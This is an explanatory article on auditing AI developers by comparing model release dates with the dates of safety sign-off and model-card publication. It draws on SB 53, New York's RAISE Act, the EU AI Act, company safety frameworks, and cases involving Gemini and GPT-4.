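# Comparing AI model release dates with safety review and documentation dates

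## The three dates and why they are compared

Comparing the dates of an AI model's release, safety review and safety document is a way to check whether the developer kept its promise to review the model before release and publish the document by release day. Anyone could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from 25 March 2025, according to the timeline in *Open Letter Background Information*, by the campaign group PauseAI. The safety document, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), has a publication date of 16 April, 22 days later.

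### What developers review and what they publish

In a pre-deployment safety review, a developer assesses what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards are good enough. Testers measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and try to provoke the model into forbidden behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. Some developers add "assurance evaluations", which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes as tests by a separate team, using prompts that the development team cannot see.

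A safety review must include both testing and a decision by someone with the authority to approve or stop the launch. That decision should follow from the findings. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments under the EU's AI Act, agree to base their go/no-go decisions on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the nonprofit's grading of AI companies, reproduces this measure.

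Developers usually set out these rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for, what safeguards those risks trigger and who decides on release. Most frameworks use capability thresholds. The developer describes in advance a level of ability that would be dangerous, tests whether the model has reached it, and commits to stronger safeguards if it has. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

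Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, and sixteen of them agreed to do so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Nine set out conditions for halting a deployment, and nine stated when or how often evaluations must take place. Cohere and NVIDIA did neither. An auditor needs a rule to judge the dates against. If a company has never said when its evaluations must happen, a late evaluation may be unwise without breaking any promise in its framework.

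California has since turned part of this voluntary practice into law. Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers (big companies building the most capable models) to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. It adds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A company that launches a model without following the order of steps in its own framework can therefore face legal trouble as well as embarrassment.

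The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. When it is unclear who has the authority to approve a release, it is hard to say on which day it was approved.

A system card is the developer's public report on a model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card and says it is meant to provide essential information on a model, including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. The idea that such reports should cover set topics goes back at least to July 2023, when Google and other companies made commitments at the White House. According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn,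 2025), the companies agreed to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to cover the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

The card describes the review but can come out well before or well after the review ends, so the two need separate dates.

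### The dates and the two gaps

In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety committee approves a model on 3 March, and the company releases it to the public on 5 March and publishes the system card on 12 March.

The release date, 5 March, is the day a given group of people could first use a given model version. One model can have several release dates, since staff, selected testers, paying customers and the general public may get it on different days, so anyone who gives a release date has to name the group. The sign-off date, 3 March, is the day the person or body with authority approved that version for that release. Approval of an earlier version or a smaller launch does not count. The documentation date, 12 March, is the day the public safety document for that version first appeared. Later revisions of the document do not change this date.

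Two subtractions turn the dates into measures, both in days:

review gap = release date − sign-off date

documentation lag = documentation date − release date

The invented release has a review gap of 2 and a documentation lag of 7. A positive number is good for the review gap but bad for the documentation lag. The review gap is positive when approval came before launch and negative when it came after. The documentation lag is positive when the card was late, and zero or negative when the card was out by the day of release. If the review gap is 0, approval and launch fell on the same day, and only the times of day would show which came first.

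The two measures can also come apart. Here is the same release (A) beside two invented variants:

| Release | Sign-off | Public launch | System card | Review gap | Documentation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | 5 March | 12 March | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 March | 5 March | 5 March | 2 | 0 |
| C | 9 March | 5 March | 5 March | −4 | 0 |

Release A has a sound review record but a late card. Release B has a sound review record and an on-time card. The committee approved release C four days after the public had started using it. To someone who can see only the launch and the card, releases B and C look identical, and both look better than A.

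### Why the order matters

A review can prevent harm only while the developer can still add safeguards, narrow the launch or cancel it. For some models, release ends that chance permanently. Schuett points out that a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after publishing them. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw access, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model.

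Incentives also change at launch. Schuett argues that even before a release, a pause is so costly to a developer that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and may comply with the framework only superficially. After a release, an unfavourable finding means taking a product away from customers who already depend on it. A committee that meets on 9 March to consider a model launched on 5 March is under more pressure to approve it than one that meets on 3 March, even if both have the same test results.

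The argument for publishing the document by release is that customers, researchers and governments need it to judge a model's known limits when use begins. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared models to cars and planes, telling Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring those to market quickly and look into safety later.

Delay also matters more in a fast-moving field. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, a card published three weeks late is missing for about a fifth of the time before the next major release. The estimate dates from 2024, so the share may well be higher now.

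### What internal audit does

"Internal audit" can loosely mean any audit that a company carries out on itself. In corporate governance, as Schuett explains, it means a specific function, usually a team, that evaluates whether the company's risk management, control and governance processes are adequate and effective. The team is organisationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. Here the term has only the corporate governance meaning, because an auditor who compares release dates must be free to report that senior people launched a model too early.

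The Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global body, is the standard description of where this team sits. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a version revised in July 2026. At an AI developer, the teams that build and launch a model would, roughly, own the risk from day to day. Specialists in safety, security or compliance would support those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit would check both groups on the board's behalf. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, notes that internal auditors do this without taking on management responsibility or decision-making authority. An internal auditor should therefore never sign off a release, because the same auditor may later have to review that approval.

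Schuett proposes that internal audit verify whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, by attending meetings, conducting interviews and reviewing documents. It is unclear how many developers have anyone to do this. From public information, Schuett concluded that the leading companies did not seem to have set up an internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues, writing in December 2025, found little evidence that outside assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks. The IIA says that internal audit is not mandatory for every organisation. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about systemic risk, but lets them decide who provides it.

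Auditors test controls, which are steps that a company builds into its work to prevent or catch failures. Here the control is a rule such as "no model version goes to the public until the safety committee has approved it". Auditors examine a control in two ways, and the clearest definitions are in *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of controls over financial reporting. The definitions also apply fairly well to other controls.

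To assess design effectiveness, the auditor determines whether the control would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. If the rule above covered only "major" releases and let the product team decide which releases were major, it would be badly designed even if everyone followed it. The committee could approve every model it saw in good time while other models were released without its review.

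To test operating effectiveness, the auditor determines whether a control is working as designed and whether the person who performs it has the authority and competence to do so. A timely signature from someone with no power to approve the launch fails this test. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the difference between documentation and practice with the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found a systematic failure to follow documented procedures.

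Comparing dates is mainly a test of operating effectiveness. The auditor lists the launches, finds the sign-off for each and calculates the time between the two dates. The comparison can also expose a design fault if a launch has no sign-off because the rule never required one. The PCAOB holds that a control can be effective despite some deviations, but the auditor must work out what each deviation implies.

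### Who makes the comparison

An internal auditor can in principle see all three dates, and looks mainly for launches that came before the review was complete and approvals given after launch. Gomez and colleagues list "deployment decisions taken without required safety sign-offs" among the events that would justify an unscheduled audit. They also suggest checking cryptographically that the model version in public use is the one that went through safety evaluation. Without that check, a review gap of 2 could be the difference between the approval date of one version and the launch date of another.

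Watchdogs, meaning outside people and groups who hold a developer to its promises or to the law without access to its internal records, usually have only two of the dates. They can see when a model became available to the public and when its card appeared, which is enough to calculate the documentation lag. They usually can't calculate the review gap, because the sign-off date normally stays inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous verification by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor could calculate both measures.

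Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish its safety reports on a set timeline, which would establish when the documentation lag starts and ends. They also asked for the names of outside testers and the exact testing timelines. Testing dates would not supply the missing sign-off date, but they would let outsiders check at least part of what a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that April, which was that the company had tested the model before releasing it. The spokesperson gave no dates.

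## What counts as a release, and of which model

The public launch, which the UK lawmakers wanted Google to treat as deployment, is only one stage in a model's release. Developers also keep changing a model after launch, so an auditor has to find out which version people were using on a given day.

### The stages of a release

The developer's staff are the first to use a new model. Some only test it, while others may already use it to write code or run experiments. Selected partners often get access next, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit coalition, recommends that developers study a model's effects in a limited, experimental setting like this before considering full deployment.

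Some developers test a model on the public before announcing it. They put it on a comparison website, where visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Developers often label the first announced stage "experimental" or "preview", meaning that the model may still change. The label is a poor guide to how many people have access. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" when anyone could already use it for free. "General availability" usually means that the developer has dropped the preview label and now sells the model as a finished product. Access may also open on different dates for different users. Paying subscribers may get a model before other users do, and the application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own software, may open on another day. Cloud platforms, which resell models to businesses, may add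 it on yet another date.

The stages can also overlap, so that one model is both a preview and a mass-market product. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that when Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, developers got it as a preview while consumers could use it in the Gemini app and in NotebookLM, Google's research assistant.

Choosing a different release stage can reverse the result of a date comparison. Release A, an invented example, has its sign-off on 3 March, public launch on 5 March and system card on 12 March. Suppose the 5 March launch was a preview, other groups got the same version on other days, and one committee approval covered them all.

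| Who gets access | Release date (2026) | Review gap | Documentation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 February | −29 | 38 |
| Selected partners | 16 February | −15 | 24 |
| Visitors to a comparison website | 23 February | −8 | 17 |
| The public, as a preview | 5 March | 2 | 7 |
| Businesses, through the API | 12 March | 9 | 0 |
| All customers, at general availability | 7 April | 35 | −26 |

The developer could truthfully report a documentation lag of 0 days by counting from the API launch, and a critic could truthfully report 24 days by counting from partner access. An auditor needs to know which stage the rule covers to choose between the two figures.

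A rule on safety review could reasonably apply to any of these stages, including the first, because staff who give a model access to the company's own systems can cause harm before any customer sees it. But if the developer's framework requires approval only before outside access, the −29 in the first row is not an exception.

A rule on public documents makes most sense if it applies from the moment the public can use the model, since a developer can brief its staff and partners privately. Tying either rule to general availability would be a mistake, because a developer could then postpone its duties by keeping the preview label, however many people were using the model.

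### What the laws count as deployment

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the bill in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines deploying such a model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes third-party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

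Internal use is not deployment under California law because staff are not third parties. Large developers' frameworks must still describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They do not have to publish a report on a model that they use only internally.

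The Californian definition has no exception for previews, free access or small numbers of users, so a preview for subscribers is a deployment. Whether partner access counts as deployment depends on its purpose. The exclusion applies if a security firm tests the model for flaws on the developer's behalf, but probably not if the firm uses the model to protect its own clients.

Anonymous public testing is harder to classify. Visitors to a comparison website use the model for their own questions, but the developer can argue that it posted the model there for evaluation. The act does not specify whose purpose counts. It also does not define "release date", although developers must state one in the report they publish with a new model. A developer that opened access to a model in six stages therefore has to choose which date to report.

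New York's RAISE Act originally defined deployment more broadly. Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* reproduces the original wording, in which to deploy meant "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to others, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. Under that wording, a company whose engineers used a finished model for everyday work would have deployed it.

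The governor signed that version in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the definition of deployment with California's, including its exclusion for development and evaluation, so internal use no longer counts as deployment in New York either.

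One New York rule still applies to it. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so it doesn't show an auditor when anyone reviewed a model.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as "the first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model "on the Union market". Making available means supplying the system or model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not customers pay. Because only the first supply counts, later launches to wider groups do not change the date a model was placed on the market.

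The EU definition has no exception for previews either. A preview sold through an API would count, and so would a free one offered as part of the company's business. The Act excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". That exclusion covers a laboratory's internal experiments, but it is less clear how it would apply to a large group of outside testers.

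Using a model internally can count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models applies the term to use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unannounced model for customer service might therefore have placed it on the market before any customer could query it directly. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

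Company frameworks add their own definitions. The glossary in the 17 April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts any release to people outside Google as an external deployment. Google promises to assess a new model's dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. It may skip that assessment for low-risk deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Even a release without an assessment should therefore have a sign-off date.

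Google also singles out "high-risk internal deployments", in which staff use a model for work such as automating AI research or building security systems. For models that have reached certain capability levels, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before allowing such use, so a release to staff can need its own sign-off.

### When an update is a new model

Developers also change models after people have started using them. A new version may only fix a formatting error, or it may perform far better than the one the committee approved. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and New York's law uses the same words.

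Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each requires a large developer to describe in its own framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could make the same change, and only one might have to publish anything. An auditor has to find the developer's criterion and then judge whether the developer applied it consistently.

Under the laws, training computation includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer therefore cannot argue that an updated frontier model falls below the threshold because the update itself took little computation.

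The EU's definition of "substantial modification" covers AI systems, meaning complete products, but not the general-purpose models inside them. Under the Commission's guidelines for models, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵.

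The test is meant to identify who is responsible for a modified model. It would be a poor guide to when a developer should review its own updates, because a setting that makes a model reason for longer may need no extra training.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model at its first external deployment. It also assesses a later version "if the model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google wrote that it looks for such changes with capability evaluations, including automated benchmarks, in areas such as coding and reasoning. It does not have to repeat a step if the earlier result is still appropriate.

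### The Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini uses more computation to reason before answering. Google released an upgrade to Deep Think on 12 February 2026, while version 3.0 of the framework was in force. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the company's top consumer plan, could use the upgrade in the Gemini app, according to *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement. Researchers, engineers and businesses could request early access through the API.

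The upgrade came without a new model card. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google about it. Gallagher gives the fullest account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

That is 2.7 times the older score, on a benchmark for one of the abilities that Google had listed. The increase seems clearly material, so Google's trigger appears to have applied. The trigger committed Google to an assessment, but the passage containing it does not mention publication, so a missing card does not by itself show that Google broke this part of its framework.

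Midas asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model and that the model's existing evaluations applied. Google had published those the previous November in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that the company had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

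The two replies are compatible if, for example, Google reused its tests for dangerous capabilities and ran new ones for everyday content safety. As Gallagher reports them, neither reply gave a date for the evaluations or the approval, so nobody outside Google can calculate the review gap.

On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Midas took this as a sign that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. In Gallagher's reading, users appear to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation.

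Several facts support that reading. SiliconANGLE reported that, according to Google, the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Gemini 3.1 Pro had debuted in Deep Think the week before. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Google had also published a separate card for an earlier version of the mode, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August 2025, so calling Deep Think a mode does not explain why the February upgrade had no card.

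Google's first reply may still be defensible. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older card for its architecture and training data. Under the glossary that Google adopted in April, versions are the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. If 3.1 Pro shares that run with 3 Pro, Google could call both Gemini 3 Pro in this sense. But the glossary also provides for additional testing of new versions, so being the same model would not exempt 3.1 Pro from review.

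The documentation lag depends on which model Deep Think was running. If it was already running 3.1 Pro, the lag was 7 days for Ultra subscribers and 0 days for people who first got the model on 19 February. If it was running the unchanged Gemini 3 Pro, a public safety document already existed, so there was no lag.

SB 53, in force since January, raises the same question. Under the act, giving paying subscribers access counts as deployment if the model was above the computation threshold. The model would have needed a new report by 12 February if it had been substantially modified, but not if it was unchanged. The act lets the developer decide what "substantially" means.

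Google has since made its criterion harder to check from outside. The April version of the framework (3.1) uses the term "substantial modification" and sets two conditions for a further assessment. The model must have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, as before, and Google must now also believe that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. Version 3.0 mentioned that possibility only as the reason for requiring a further assessment.

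An outsider can compare two benchmark scores but cannot establish what Google believed about a risk. If the new rule had applied in February, the ARC-AGI-2 result would have met the first condition without settling whether the second was met.

### Reusing an older model's evaluations

A developer that updates a model every few weeks can't repeat every test each time, and often doesn't need to. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each capability level it considers critical. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model developed before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. It calls the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer.

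On that reasoning, the case for reusing the Gemini 3 Pro results was weakest for cyberattacks, where Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold and used up the buffer. Google also says it tests again when it detects a significant jump in capability, and the ARC-AGI-2 score looked like such a jump.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card contains results from a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. Google found that the model had not reached a critical level in any area it tested, though it was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. On a set of AI research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, up from 1.04 but still below the alert threshold.

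These findings make it less likely that the early release put anyone in serious danger, if Deep Think was running on the same model. But the card gives only the month of the results, so it doesn't establish whether Google had them by 12 February.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued that a model's capability depends on how much computation is used for each query. With more computation, a model can reason for longer or try several solutions and choose the best, so the same weights can score very differently on the same test. A large rise in a benchmark score therefore does not prove that a model is new, which makes Google's claim that Deep Think was running on the old model more plausible.

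Brown's point also weakens the case for reusing old evaluations. If testers gave Gemini 3 Pro little computation per query, their results do not show what it could do in a mode that uses much more. Launching that mode would then require a review even though the weights had not changed.

Developers should test a model with at least as much computation as users will be able to spend on it, and record the amount. If Google had done that for Gemini 3 Pro, it could reasonably have relied on the old results for a mode that uses more computation on the same weights, though not for new weights. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google promised to test models with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", meaning the tools and methods that people might add to get more out of them. In April it added "inference compute", the computation spent on answering, to that sentence.

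In the cyber tests, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google accounted for the cost of the extra computation. Google found no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable in that area, even with a great deal of computation. Results on a benchmark of reasoning puzzles are therefore a reason to rerun the other tests, but they can't predict how the model will do on them.

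To be useful for comparing dates, an approval should therefore specify the mode and the computation limit as well as the model version. If a committee approved a version for ordinary use in November and the company switched on a mode that used far more computation in February, a record with only the version's name would suggest that the new mode had been reviewed three months before its release, when nobody had reviewed it.

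## When a review is complete, and what retroactive approval means

An approval that specifies the version, mode and computation limit still needs a date, and a safety review can appear to end on several different days. It could be the day testers finish their work, someone writes up the results, advisers give an opinion, an executive decides, or engineers switch on any safeguards the decision required. A company that says it "completed its review" before launch could mean any of these events.

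### Five possible end dates

Suppose the review of release A, the invented model launched to the public on 5 March, ran like this:

| Moment | Date | Days before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Testers finish the last test run | 24 February | 9 |
| Staff send the report to the advisory group | 26 February | 7 |
| The advisory group recommends approval | 2 March | 3 |
| The authorised person decides | 3 March | 2 |
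| Engineers meet the last condition by switching on a new misuse monitor | 6 March | −1 |

An auditor should count the review gap from the day of the approval decision or the day the last condition for launch was met, whichever came later. Suppose a company launched two days after the decision. If the approval was unconditional, the gap is 2. If the approver required a monitor to be running at launch and it started running a day after launch, the gap is −1, because the company launched before it had permission. A condition for after the launch, such as repeating a test within 30 days, does not change the gap.

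Some of these moments are much easier to date than others. Computers usually log when a test ran, but that date proves little, because the tests may show that the model is dangerous, and testing may continue after a proper decision. A report takes days to write and changes as people comment on it, so the most useful date is when its author sent the final version to the people who had to read it. The advisory group's minutes should give the date of its recommendation. The decision matters most but may be the least documented, since an executive can approve a launch with a few words in a meeting.

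Companies occasionally publish the date of an intermediate step in a review. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met its Critical threshold. These findings assessed Astra's capabilities but did not approve its release, so an outsider who treated either date as the end of the review would calculate the wrong gap between review and release.

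### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides safety review between staff, advisers and the company's leadership. Before OpenAI deploys a covered model, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) uses this report to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and it assesses whether the safeguards described in a separate Safeguards Report are good enough. The leadership appoints SAG members for one-year terms. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions or stronger safeguards.

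The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on a launch and accepts any remaining risk. The SAG cannot approve a launch, and OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the SAG's participation so that the group cannot "filibuster". A launch before the SAG's recommendation may therefore have had a valid sign-off, although the auditor should still ask why the SAG's work was unfinished. The board of directors can later reverse a decision, which withdraws permission from that day on but does not change the original sign-off date.

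OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning. That promise does not cover the chief executive's decision, which fixes the sign-off date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations in California and the EU, partly addresses this. For models within its scope, OpenAI documents why it considers the systemic risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. However, someone could write the justification before or after the decision, so an auditor should ask for the message or minute in which the leadership gave permission. If the chief executive delegated the decision, the auditor should also ask for proof that the delegation was in force that day.

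Responsibilities can also shift between releases. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An auditor checking a release from that summer would have to establish who was responsible for the reports then. OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), because it no longer thought the document fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An auditor should judge each release by the version that applied on its release date.

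Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) give final approval to each Risk Report and make "the ultimate determination" on any deployment plans that follow from it. The RSO is in charge of implementing the company's safety framework. Each Risk Report assesses the dangers of all the models that Anthropic has deployed publicly and of some that it uses internally.

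Anthropic may argue that its models add little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must also explicitly approve the Risk Report. The approval is then complete only when every approver has agreed.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model, so a report's approval date is a poor substitute for a model's sign-off date. The RSO also approves relevant deployment decisions. Suppose the RSO approved a model's deployment on 8 August, Anthropic launched it on 10 August, and the two officials approved the next Risk Report on 20 September. The true review gap is 2 days, but using the report's approval date gives −41 days, which looks like a serious breach.

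Each Risk Report leaves several dated records. The report describes the company's models and actions up to a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The chief executive and the RSO must promptly send their decision to the board and the Trust, and any external reviewer receives the report within a week of its submission to those bodies. An auditor can compare the dates on these messages, some of which are held outside the company, with the approval date. For an individual deployment decision, the auditor would need the RSO's own records.

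Anthropic also commits to looking back at certain internal deployments that took place between reports, discussing how it made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable. This re-examines earlier decisions, and would count as retroactive approval only if nobody had given permission at the time.

Which version of the policy applies also matters at Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), an automated record of changes to company policies, lists a later text dated 14 August.

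Google's framework does not identify the "appropriate governance function" that may accept a remaining risk, so outsiders cannot tell whose approval to ask about. An internal auditor would first need to find the document that gave a particular body this authority, and then look for that body's decision.

### Retroactive approval

An approval is retroactive if a rule required approval before release, some group had access before the approval, and the approval covered the same version and the same release. For example, the committee approved the invented release C four days after launch. A release that nobody ever approved has no sign-off date and therefore no review gap, so an auditor should record it as missing an approval, never as a gap of zero.

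People used an unauthorised model for four days, so late approval does not undo the exception. The committee should still carry out the review, because it may add safeguards or withdraw the model. An honestly dated late approval also gives the company's auditor an accurate record. Backdating the approval is much more serious than approving late.

Four other situations can produce similar records, and an auditor needs a way to tell each of them apart.

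A late write-up records, after launch, a decision that was made before it. For example, a committee approves a model on 3 March, the model launches on 5 March, and the secretary types the minutes on 9 March. The real gap is 2 days, although the minutes' creation date suggests −4. To accept the earlier date, the auditor should find a record from before the launch that shows who decided and what they approved, such as a message sent to the launch team on the evening of 3 March. Participants' recollections are weak evidence because by 9 March they know the launch has happened and have reason to remember agreeing to it. If no pre-launch record exists, the auditor should treat the approval as unproven.

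A conditional approval is given before launch but permits the launch only if something else happens. The auditor checks whether the approver set the conditions, and the company met them all, before launch. This check doesn't work if the conditions are vague. People can argue afterward about whether "subject to satisfactory monitoring" was met, whereas "only after the monitor has run on all API traffic for 24 hours" gives the auditor a time to look up.

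The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing risk to acceptable levels in the interim if it determined that a model needed stronger safeguards but could not implement them immediately. If an approver accepted interim measures before launch, the relevant date is when those measures took effect, even if the full safeguards were implemented weeks later.

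Emergencies are the one case in which a company may legitimately make a change before finishing its review. The idea comes from IT change management, the procedures organisations use to control changes to their computer systems. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, waiting for the next approval meeting would do more harm than fixing the system at once. A typical procedure lets a designated manager authorise the fix quickly and requires a full review soon after. In AI, a developer might discover on a Saturday night that users can trick a live model into giving weapons advice, and replace it with a patched version that the safety committee examines on Monday.

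A release qualifies for retroactive approval only if the company had already defined what counts as an emergency and named the people who can authorise emergency changes. One of those people must have given permission before the change, the change must have gone no further than the emergency required, and the company must have finished the full review by its deadline. A new model launched early to match a competitor would not qualify, even if the sales team considered the launch urgent.

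OpenAI's framework includes a "fast track" for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. The company can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, which shortens the review but does not postpone it until after launch. The framework's security practices for models with High capability also require formal change management, including approval of changes to systems and infrastructure before deployment. Neither provision would excuse retroactive approval of an ordinary product launch.

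The hardest case to spot is when the approval covers a different snapshot (one fixed version of a model's weights) from the one released. If engineers fine-tuned the model again between approval and launch, the approval date still comes before the release date. The auditor should compare the identifier of the weights in the approval record with that of the weights serving users on release day. If they differ, the auditor should check whether the company's rules extended the approval to the newer snapshot.

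Under OpenAI's rules, a model that the company has fine-tuned or distilled (trained to imitate another model) from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly. If a model is exempted this way, an auditor would need to see who judged that its capabilities had not risen significantly, and when.

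The tested snapshot can also legitimately differ from the released one. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with a version that almost never refuses, which may require a separate model variant, because refusals could hide what the model can do. Requiring the tested and released weights to match would therefore produce false alarms. The approved and released weights should match, and the report should explain how the tested variant relates to them.

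### The GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo episodes

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to approve releases. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he told the company's directors that December that the panel had approved three contested GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents, which showed that the panel had approved only one.

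Toner's request was a simple audit test because it replaced a statement about approvals with the records of them. An auditor needs a separate entry for each feature, since a single "approved" covering all three would have hidden the two that lacked approval. The records cannot show whether Altman knew the statement was wrong. Because a review has five moments, someone could easily confuse features that the panel had received or discussed with features that it had approved. Whatever the reason for the error, directors who accepted the statement would have been relying on approvals that did not exist.

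Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a new version of its Bing search engine in India before the panel approved it. Lawmakers summarised the episode, based on New York Times reporting, in a letter they sent to Altman on 8 August 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). Microsoft at first denied the testing, but reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee's whistleblowing report and scrutiny from the press.

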